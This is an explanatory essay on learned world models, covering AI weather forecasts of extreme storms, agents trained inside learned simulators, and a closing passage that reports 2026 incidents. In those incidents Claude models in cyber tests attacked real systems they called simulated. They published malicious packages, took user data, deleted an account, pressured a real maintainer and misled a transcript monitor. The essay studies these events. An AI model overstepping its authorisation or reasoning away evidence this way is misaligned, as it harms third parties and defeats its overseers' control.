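The same researchers trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. Solving the equations in reverse fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. A learned model nevertheless gave useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think such models do not learn the weather as one might learn a video, which plays equally well in both directions. They think this partly because the past was consistently harder to predict and partly because of tests like Hakim and Masanam's.

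That seems right. Pangu's data contain no individual thunderclouds, so it probably misses the butterfly effect because it leaves them out, not because it misrepresents them. It has learned how large weather systems behave on average, given the clouds that usually accompany them.

### Removing the strongest storms

A *gray swan* is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Nobody can test a forecast of a storm that has not happened. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore created gray swans by deleting real storms from the training data. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, from scratch, five on each of five versions of ERA5. They tested the copies on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that roughly correspond to Category 5, the strongest class.

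| What they removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong tropical cyclones | About the same |
| All data with tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, also about a quarter | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only, or in the North Atlantic only | Partly successful in the ocean concerned |

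Lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. The third group's training data contained no tropical pressure below 988 hPa. When Hurricane Lee reached Category 5 in 2023, almost all forecasts from the first two groups predicted pressures below 970 hPa, but every forecast from the third stayed above 980. When the researchers started the third group's forecasts from storms already below 988 hPa, the networks predicted that the storms would weaken. Since the networks received the correct starting state, the error was in their prediction of what would happen next. The simulated balls in the video study similarly drifted towards familiar speeds.

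The same networks had trained on many pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, where deep winter storms are common, but this did not help them forecast tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive those winter storms, whereas tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing vapour. Training on strong cyclones from a different ocean did help. Networks with no strong Western Pacific cyclones in their training data still predicted that such storms would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 test storms there, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data.

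These networks therefore seem to be reliable for the kinds of weather process they have encountered, up to roughly the strength at which they encountered them, rather than for a set of pressures or places. Within that range, FourCastNet has a decent claim to knowledge because its forecasts change in the right way when the weather does. Beyond it, the forecasts look just as plausible and carry no warning. Sun and colleagues expect other models that learn in the same way to share this limit, but they tested only one model and one kind of extreme.

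### Records, and what counts as the truth

Studies of real record-breaking weather give a less clear picture. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and others found this year that physics-based forecasts were better than AI ones on record-breaking extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026) revisited that comparison for 2020 with three AI models. On record heat and cold, all three beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast when the researchers scored the forecasts against ERA5, but lost to it when the researchers used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather instead. On record winds, the physics-based forecast did better against both references. The researchers conclude that the benchmark does not show that AI models have a general inability to extrapolate.

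Newer models that produce many forecasts at once do better on heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), record temperatures exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble much more often than they exceeded every forecast in the AI ensembles. The paper also cautions that the error on record days alone, which researchers often report, is not a proper measure. A forecaster who exaggerated every hot day would look accurate on record days.

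A local record is also an easier test than Sun and colleagues' experiment. A temperature unheard of in one town may be ordinary in another, and a model trained on the whole globe can learn from both. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies this idea to Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024. Learning from other regions may also explain a finding by Rackow and others, reported by Sun and colleagues, that AI models' short-term forecasts held up fairly well under climate change. Such a forecast starts from weather that is already warmer and has to predict only the next few days, whereas a projection over decades has to predict the warming itself. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite simplified models that failed to do this when some variables were missing from their data.

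The choice of reference affects what the models' states are about, as well as their scores. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues tested two Google DeepMind models trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational data. The models' winds were still too weak and close to ERA5's. If such a model's function is to continue ERA5, its weak winds may be accurate. If its function is to forecast the wind, it consistently misrepresents the wind in the same direction, like the compass with a magnet permanently beside it. People use these models to decide whether to evacuate, which is a good reason to prefer the second reading. The cyclone database gave WeatherNext Cyclones a standard closer to that use.

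The AI models' cyclones were too weak but had roughly the right structure. In real storms, stronger winds go with lower pressure. The rank correlation between wind speed and pressure was −0.83 in one AI model and −0.84 in the other, close to the −0.88 in the operational data.

### Why a good average can hide a bad miss

FourCastNet's average scores for global and tropical weather were about the same with or without strong cyclones in its training data. To see how this can happen, suppose two models each make 10,000 wind forecasts, including one for a violent storm.

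| | Error on 9,999 ordinary forecasts | Error on the storm | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 m/s | 10 m/s | 2.00 m/s | 2.00 m/s |
| Model B | 1.9 m/s | 30 m/s | 1.90 m/s | 1.92 m/s |

Model B has the lower average error on both measures, even though the second squares the errors and so gives large misses extra weight. But Model A would be more useful to anyone in the storm's path. The proportions are plausible, since cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, and the strongest cyclones occupy far fewer.

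Even an average over cyclones can hide poor forecasts of the cases that matter most. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but predicted rare sudden turns less well.

Training for a low average error also weakens extremes directly. Suppose a town has a 20% chance of a 50 m/s storm in five days' time and otherwise will have a 10 m/s breeze. A model that must give one number and wants the lowest squared error should predict the mean,

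0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 m/s,

which will not happen in either case. If training uses the absolute error, as Pangu's did, the best answer is the median, 10 m/s, and the storm disappears from the forecast. On a map, averaging over the places a storm might go has a similar effect, turning one tight storm into a broad, weak one.

This smoothing does not explain the result of Sun and colleagues' experiment, because all their networks had the same training objective and those whose training data included strong cyclones did much better. A model can therefore underestimate an extreme because it blurs several outcomes together or because it has never learned that the extreme can occur, and fixing one fault may not help with the other.

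### Ensembles, constraints and artificial storms

The usual remedy for smoothing is an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible future. WeatherNext Cyclones trains on a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which for a set of forecasts X and an outcome y is

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are members picked at random. Lower is better. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second makes room for honest disagreement among the members. For the town above, an ensemble with 20% of its members at 50 m/s and the rest at 10 scores 6.4 on average. Predicting 18 every time scores 12.8, and predicting 10 scores 8. The storm now stays in the forecast, with the right probability.

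Larger ensembles are more likely to include rare events. If a model gives some outcome a chance of 1 in 500, then 50 scenarios include it about 10% of the time and 1,000 include it about 86% of the time. But a larger ensemble only helps if the model gives the outcome a realistic chance. Sun and colleagues ran 5,100 forecasts with the networks trained without strong cyclones, and none reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few came close, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

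Alet and colleagues write that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. The results do challenge it for extremes that are rare but on record, since the model learned from thousands of real storms in the cyclone database. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Alet's team did not test a storm stronger than any in the training data.

Another proposal is to build physical laws into the network. In a cyclone, the pull towards the low-pressure centre should nearly balance the forces from the circling wind and the earth's rotation. FourCastNet's storms violated this balance near the centre about equally with and without strong cyclones in the training data. Enforcing the balance might therefore make the storms more realistic without helping the model forecast strong cyclones when its training data has none. Including physics also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour at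 small scales. NeuralGCM computes large-scale flow from equations and leaves the rest to a network, yet Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that its ensemble lacked the rapid growth of small errors.

Researchers can try to simulate the worst storms when the archive lacks them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm took a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data. This could extend a model's range, but only as far as the simulator is reliable. Storms simulated by a learned model may reproduce the limits they are meant to remove. Sun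 and colleagues therefore favour using an AI model that needs little compute to pick out the simulations heading towards an extreme, and a physics-based model to simulate the storm itself.

Human forecasters already combine both kinds of model. Alet and colleagues found that adding WeatherNext Cyclones to a weighted average of the models the National Hurricane Center consults reduced track errors by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%, partly because the AI model tends to make different mistakes from the others. The existing average was still better than the AI model alone at predicting intensity several days ahead.

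Physics-based models are useful even when they are less accurate on average, because their equations apply to storms of any strength, although the approximate formulas they also use may not. An AI model gives no sign when a storm is outside the range of its training data, and 1,000 scenarios from the same network may all be wrong. If they all show a moderate storm while a physics-based model shows a catastrophic one, the forecaster at least knows to investigate before telling people to stay at home.

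## Agents that train or plan inside a learned model

An agent that learns entirely inside one world model gets all its experience from that model, so it can't check the model against others, as a human weather forecaster can. Engineers accept the risk of undetected errors because practice in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A world model is also reusable. As Oh explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), an agent can keep what it has learned about how its environment changes and take on a new task by changing only the goal.

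### Practising in a dream

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) is the best-known early example. They trained an agent to play a scene from the shooting game *Doom*, in which monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The agent had three parts:

- The *compressor* turns each picture into 64 numbers, z, from which a decoder can roughly redraw it.
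- The *predictor* is a network with a memory, h. From z, h and the agent's action, it gives a probability distribution for the next z and the probability that the player dies.
- The *controller* chooses the action by multiplying z and h by a set of weights. It has only 1,088 weights, compared with about 6 million in the other two parts.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train the compressor and the predictor. They then trained the controller without the game, in what they called the agent's "dream". The predictor generated a z, the controller responded with an action, and the predictor generated the next z, until the player died. An evolutionary algorithm tried many controllers in the dream and generated new ones from those that survived longest. Finally, they tested the best controller in the real game.

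In early experiments, the controller found a way to win without dodging fireballs. In some games it moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing and made any fireball that began to form disappear. The monsters in the real game don't respond to the player this way. The controller could find such moves partly because it had access to h, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

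The predictor's error was in the transitions, because certain movements made a fireball disappear in the dream but would not have done so in the game. Its state couldn't be wrong about where the monsters' fireballs were, since a dream contains no real monsters. The training data probably gave little protection against the transition error, because someone playing at random would seldom make the same series of movements as the controller.

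### Why randomness helped

The predictor's distribution covers several possibilities, such as the monster firing or not firing. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often the unlikely ones occur. Roughly, it replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). A monster that fires with probability 0.1 at τ = 1 would fire with probability 0.13 at τ = 1.15 and about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1.

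| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature was almost perfect in the dream, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. Because of a fault in the dream, the monsters never fired at that temperature, whatever the controller did. The controller had not found a trick to stop them, and it had no reason to learn to dodge.

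Raising the temperature to 1.15 helped because it made the monsters' responses vary, so tricks that depended on an exact response stopped working. It also made the fireballs less predictable and the dream harder than the real game, so an agent that survived in the dream was well prepared for the game. At 1.30 the dream was so hard that the agent learned less, although its scores in the real game varied less from game to game.

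The dream scores were not enough to choose the right temperature, because the controller that scored highest in the dream did worst in the real game. Choosing the temperature still required testing controllers in the real game.

### Why a better optimiser can do worse

*Model exploitation* is an agent's use of errors in its world model to score well in the model while doing badly in reality. It differs from the more familiar problem of a badly written objective. In many of the 26 cases that Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), systems followed their instructions literally but didn't do what was intended. In the *Doom* experiment, the objective was survival, which was exactly what the researchers wanted, and the fault was in the world model the agent trained in.

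A stronger optimiser makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find the errors. Say one controller in 1,000 relies on a glitch that earns 2,100 points in the dream and 200 in reality, while no other controller scores more than 1,100 in either. An optimiser that tries ten controllers at random has a 1% chance of finding the glitch. The chance rises to 63% if it tries 1,000 and nearly 100% if it tries 10,000. Once it finds that controller, it will choose it, because nothing else scores as high in the dream.

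An agent that trains inside a learned model can also cause distribution shift just by improving. As it gets better, it reaches places where the random player in the recordings never went, and the model has little data there. By contrast, the storms that made FourCastNet's forecasts fail were not caused by the forecasting system.

Long dreams can also go wrong without any exploitation. If each step is right 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils everything after it, the chance that a dream is still right after 50 steps is

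0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

This is only a rough guide, because some errors shrink over time, while others put the model in a state unlike any in its training data and make the next error more likely.

### Remedies

One remedy is to let the agent act in the real environment, retrain the model on what happens, and repeat. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended this for harder tasks. If the agent tries its fireball trick in the real game, it dies, and the model can learn from the recording. World-VLA-Loop, a recent system for training robots, uses the same approach. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. The drawback is that the agent has to make the mistake in reality, which matters little in a game but could be serious for a robot at the top of a staircase.

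Another remedy is to train several models from different random starting points. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. Methods such as MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, use an ensemble like this to keep an agent away from places where the models are unreliable. In a simple version, a plan's score is

average prediction − λ × spread of the predictions,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three models predict that ordinary dodging will last 1,050, 1,100 and 1,150 steps, and that the fireball trick will last 2,100, 300 and 2,100. The trick has the higher average, 1,500 against 1,100. But its standard deviation is 849, compared with 41 for dodging, so with λ = 1 the scores are 651 for the trick and 1,059 for dodging.

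The penalty fails if all the models make the same mistake, which is quite possible when they have learned from the same recordings. It can also discourage an agent from choosing a good plan that nobody has tried. Ha and Schmidhuber thought uncertainty estimates would help but not fully solve the problem. Researchers are still developing the idea. *Imagine-RL* (2026), for example, trains robots with a world model's predictions and estimates how much to trust them.

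A third option is to vary the dream. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) randomly switches off parts of the predictor during the agent's training, so the agent practises in many slightly different dreams, and a trick that works in only one of them is less useful.

### Dreamer and the diamonds

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, limits the accumulation of errors by keeping its dreams short. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a given latent state. The agent can therefore stop dreaming after T steps and use

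r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + V(z_T),

where each r is a predicted reward and V is the critic's estimate of the rest. (The full version gives later rewards less weight.) The critic can also be wrong, of course, and it learns partly from the dreams.

According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third version of Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. During training, it could play the real game to test what it had learned. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which instead learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside its own model.

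Experienced Minecraft players need about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. No earlier agent had found a diamond by learning from recordings alone. Training inside the learned model also produced better results than copying the human players' actions.

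Hafner and colleagues also tested the model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best rival model. After the player placed a few blocks, the rival model often added large structures that nobody had built. Tests like this can reveal faults that don't show up in an agent's score.

Several features of Dreamer 4 guard against a misleading dream:

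- The model receives slightly noisy versions of its past frames, which makes it less sensitive to its own small errors. (Noise had the same benefit for the orbit networks.)
- A penalty discourages the agent from straying too far from what the human players did, which keeps it where the model has data.
- The model learns how the game changes from ordinary play, and not from a selection of successful clips. Otherwise, it might learn that things usually turn out well.
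- The model has no information about which task the agent is attempting. If it did, it might learn that players who are looking for diamonds find them, and show diamonds to an agent that had done nothing to deserve them.

The model remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change in its simulations. But when the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of the recordings, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had all the actions. It also predicted them fairly well in parts of the game for which it had only unlabelled video. A model can therefore learn a lot from unlabelled video if it also has a modest amount of data about actions, at least when the same buttons do the same things everywhere.

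### MuZero and the two lifts

Unlike Dreamer agents, MuZero does not learn to reconstruct what it observes. Google DeepMind introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned by searching through future moves with the true rules of the game. MuZero has to learn a substitute for those rules, and it does so with three networks. The first turns the observation into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third takes a latent state and estimates which moves are promising and the state's value, meaning the total future reward to expect from it.

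MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and move choices. Its latent state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board, or match the true state in any other way. MuZero still equalled AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a model can be wrong about the world and still be right for planning. To judge an action, a planner calculates

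E[r + γv(s′)],

the expected reward plus the value of the next state, where γ is a discount for having to wait. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation always comes out the same in both.

When a delivery robot in a lobby presses the lift button, lift A or lift B arrives with equal probability. Both go to the top floor, where the robot earns 10 points, so being in either lift is worth 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, pressing the button is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 10) = 9. A model that wrongly predicts lift A every time also gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. The two lifts are different states with the same value, so the robot loses nothing by confusing them.

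Now someone leaves a parcel in lift B, and collecting it is worth another 10 points. Pressing the button is really worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 20) = 13.5, but the false model still gives 9. Grimm and colleagues prove that as one considers more policies and value functions, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. This fits the theorem about capable agents, in which a wide enough range of goals also rules out most false models.

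If MuZero gives both lifts the same latent state, it doesn't represent which one has arrived, so it can't misrepresent it. Retraining it for the parcel would mean adding that distinction.

### How good is MuZero's model?

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three simple games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The paper compared the rewards MuZero's model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards the game gave.

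MuZero's predictions were almost perfect over a few steps for actions it would choose, but they got worse over longer ones. The error was larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was less likely to choose. In two of the games, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because the agent has no reason to adopt a good strategy that its model undervalues.

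The researchers then let MuZero search without the network that normally directs it towards promising moves. This search failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. With the network, the search mostly stayed among familiar moves, where the model was more accurate. In AlphaZero the network's guidance only saves time, but in MuZero it also seems to protect against model exploitation, much like Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from human play.

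In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate at first but became blurry after many imagined moves. The pictures from three Atari games were worse, and in Breakout the ball was missing. MuZero still played well because its search corrected some of the model's errors, but very large searches could make its play worse.

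These pictures don't show what an ordinary MuZero represents, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the system, which also pushed the latent states to preserve the board. The agents played about as well with the decoder as without it, so MuZero can apparently keep much of this information even though it doesn't need it to play well.

### What should a model leave out?

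Every compact latent state omits something, and researchers disagree about how to decide what to leave out. LeCun thinks predicting pixels wastes capacity, so he would have a model predict its own latent states without ever reconstructing the image.

This approach can fail if the encoder turns every picture into the same list of zeros. The next latent state is then always zeros too, so the model predicts it perfectly while learning nothing. Researchers call this *collapse* and prevent it by adding a term to the training loss that forces the latent states to vary.

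*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which LeCun's company AMI Labs released in October. It stacks several models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. To reach a goal, the top level plans a rough route. The first state on that route becomes a target for the next level down, and the lowest level works out the actual movements. In one test, where a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze using camera images, the system succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 73% with three and 63% with four.

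The upper levels kept information about the robot's position but not about its legs, though no one had specified this. The legs swing back and forth many times while the robot crosses the maze, so their position is hard to predict far ahead, and training favours what the model can predict. This seems to be the kind of abstraction LeCun wants. In the maze, it also made distance in the latent space a better indicator of how far the robot still had to walk.

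On videos of real robots, the same tendency made the model's plans useless. The background changed between recordings but stayed still within each one, so it was easy to predict, and the model kept it and discarded the robot arm. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to infer the robot's action from two successive latent states, which is easier if those states represent the arm. They scored the resulting plans against recordings of human operators but have not yet tried them on a physical robot.

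Some of the remaining failures come from the search for a plan rather than from the model. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) left three-level models of this kind unchanged and replaced the usual search with a network trained to propose plans, which raised success in the maze from 59% to 81%.

Those who prefer reconstruction can point to Dreamer. When its developers blocked different training signals from shaping the latent state, they found that it relied mainly on learning to predict and redraw its observations, and much less on rewards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) similarly found that adding reconstruction to MuZero made its model more faithful, though it didn't change what planning contributed. Reconstruction also lets people look at the dream, where they might notice that the monsters have stopped firing. (One can add a decoder to a latent model afterwards,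 as Zhang and colleagues did for their illustrations, but it can only show what the model kept.)

However, a model trained on reconstruction can leave out small objects that matter, as with the balls in generated videos. Guei and colleagues gave reconstruction extra weight for the Atari games, and the ball in Breakout still went missing. A model trained to predict latent states can likewise lose an arm that is hard to predict, and one trained to predict values can lose a lift that has never mattered before. So it seems best to choose the training signal based on what the agent will need, and then to check that the latent state contains it. In *世界模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, the physics-engine developer Zhang Lihua predicts that the rival approaches will coexist for a while and eventually merge.

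### Language models with a simulator to hand

A language-model agent can also use a separate world model as a tool, trying out an action there before taking it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with nine models that handle both text and images. In four interactive tasks, which included crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, the tool was a copy of the task environment, so its predictions were accurate and any failure had to come from how the agents used it.

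Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the tool than without it. Some used it less than 1% of the time. Larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones, while Llama models used it most and gained little. On questions about images, where the tool was a video generator, it made almost no difference. Qian and colleagues found that agents often simulated the wrong thing, misread the result, or failed to act on it consistently.

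The tested models are now well out of date, and newer agents may do better. The agents may also sometimes have been right not to simulate, because each simulated move used up one of a limited number of turns under the published procedure. A better simulator would not remove the difficulty of keeping track of which moves the agents had actually made, because the history they read at each turn mixed simulated and real outcomes.

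## Claude's 2026 security tests: a real system taken for a simulation

An agent that runs a simulator itself can still confuse simulated moves with real ones. It can also be wrong about whether its whole environment is simulated. Its model of its situation has to include whether the systems it can reach are real, who owns them, and whether it has permission to access them. In 2026, mistakes about these facts contributed to several Claude models entering real computer systems during tests.

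Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It found a fourth in August and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve hidden data. The testers told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the internet. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

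### What the models wrote about their surroundings

- *Claude Mythos 5* correctly recognised that the exercise was simulated, then reached the real internet and mostly went on calling it simulated. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors, and entered one company's live database.
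- *An internal research model* lost its target when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. It ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was in a sealed replica, and broke into an outside system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but assumed that they were part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
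- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, which a fault in the test prevented. It then entered a third party's system, which it also took to be part of the exercise.

Only two of the four models mistook a real system for a simulation. Opus 4.7 was instead wrong about what it had permission to do, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated.

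To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each output from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out between actions) clearly treated new evidence as real only three times, or for about 1% of actions. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and didn't address whether the rest were real. The research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, while it was debating whether the systems were real.

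Part of the gap may be reasonable, because the copies did not have the testers' assurance that everything was simulated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this assurance makes an agent 95% sure, so the odds that its surroundings are real are 1 to 19. If each output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation, and the outputs are independent, the odds after n of them are

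2ⁿ / 19.

After five outputs, the probability that the surroundings are real is 63%, and after ten it is 98%. In practice the outputs are not independent, since a simulation good enough to fake one website could probably fake the next. Even so, Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and even a strong initial belief that it was in a simulation should have weakened. Instead, it wrote that the real websites it found belonged to "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". No website can count as evidence against a simulation if its realism only shows how good the simulation is.

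The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it could not.

### A 5% chance of being wrong

When a model attacks a real system that it calls simulated, at least three explanations are possible. The model may falsely believe that the system is simulated, and be ready to stop if it learns the truth. It may reasonably think that the system is probably simulated, but give too little weight to the chance that it's real. Or it may be willing to attack whatever it believes. Reading the evidence better would correct a false belief, but wouldn't stop a model that is willing to attack a real system.

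In an example of the second possibility, again with invented numbers, an agent is 95% sure that its target is simulated. It gains 10 points for solving the exercise and loses 1,000 for attacking a real company. It can also give up 1 point to ask the testers, who know whether the target is simulated, and attack only if it is.

| | Simulated (95%) | Real (5%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | −1,000 | −40.5 |
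| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 9 | −1 | 8.5 |

Attacking can be a bad choice even if the agent's belief is sensible. If there is a 5% chance that the target is real, stopping is better than attacking whenever the harm would be more than 19 times the benefit. With the numbers in the table, attacking is worthwhile only when that chance is below about 1%.

Anthropic had nearly this conversation with Mythos 5. The researchers paused a replay of the incident and asked for the probability that its target was a real third party's system. It answered 5%. They pointed out that it had said it would not take this step if the target were real, and asked why it was going ahead. Mythos 5 replied that 5% had been a "lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less. It lowered its estimate without any new evidence about the target, after the researchers had pointed out that 5% was hard to reconcile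 with going ahead. In similar exchanges, it went from admitting possible harm to claiming certainty 56% of the time, and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

### Changing the evidence

If a belief guides an agent's actions, changing the belief should change the actions, as editing Othello-GPT's board changed its moves. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from there.

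Researchers replayed the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to put it. This pattern fits too little caution better than complete indifference, because Mythos 5 disregarded a serious possibility that its target was real but mostly respected a flat statement that it was.

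The research model looks more like a case of false belief, though one reached through biased reasoning. Near the end of its transcript, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It backed off every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. At a point soon after it lost its target, it also abandoned the task in every replay where the instructions allowed it to quit without penalty.

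Opus 4.7's relevant error was about whether it had authorisation. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, as expected, since the model already believed it was. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero.

The timing of reminders also affected whether Mythos 5 stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it read, and in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

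### The attack that clarifications did not stop

A separate incident occurred in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran 122 tests with seven models on two mock networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 tests involved Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

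Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack for AISI in a simulation. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Mythos 5's summary had described real people as "personas", stating a guess as fact. The researchers corrected such words and added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the attack would affect real people. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the maintainer.

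With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued attacking in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 of those replays.

The evidence from this incident favours the view that Mythos 5's belief about whether the harm was real made no difference to what it did, at least once the attack was under way. The agent in the table goes wrong by neglecting a 5% chance, whereas Mythos 5 went ahead in circumstances where, if asked, it would say that the harm was real. Its stated belief seemed to follow its actions. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although in 18 of 25 runs another model judged that the new observations pointed against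 any link with the exercise. Its arguments were also often poor. For example, in 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep.

In Anthropic's own replays, telling the model that real people were involved was much more effective at preventing the attack than at stopping it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which the attack started from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had started, explicit evidence that the developers were real raised the share in which it stopped only from 2% to 5%.

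This applies best to Anthropic's own Mythos 5 incident, which involved the same model and a similar momentum effect. In that incident, though, a flat statement did stop the original plan before Mythos 5 had committed to it. It applies poorly to the research model, which reliably stopped when its reasoning began with the truth, and to Opus 4.7, which never thought its target was simulated. Nobody has published comparable replays of the early Opus 4.6 incident. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. He says the failure they shared was a lack of monitoring.

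### Did it believe it was in a simulation?

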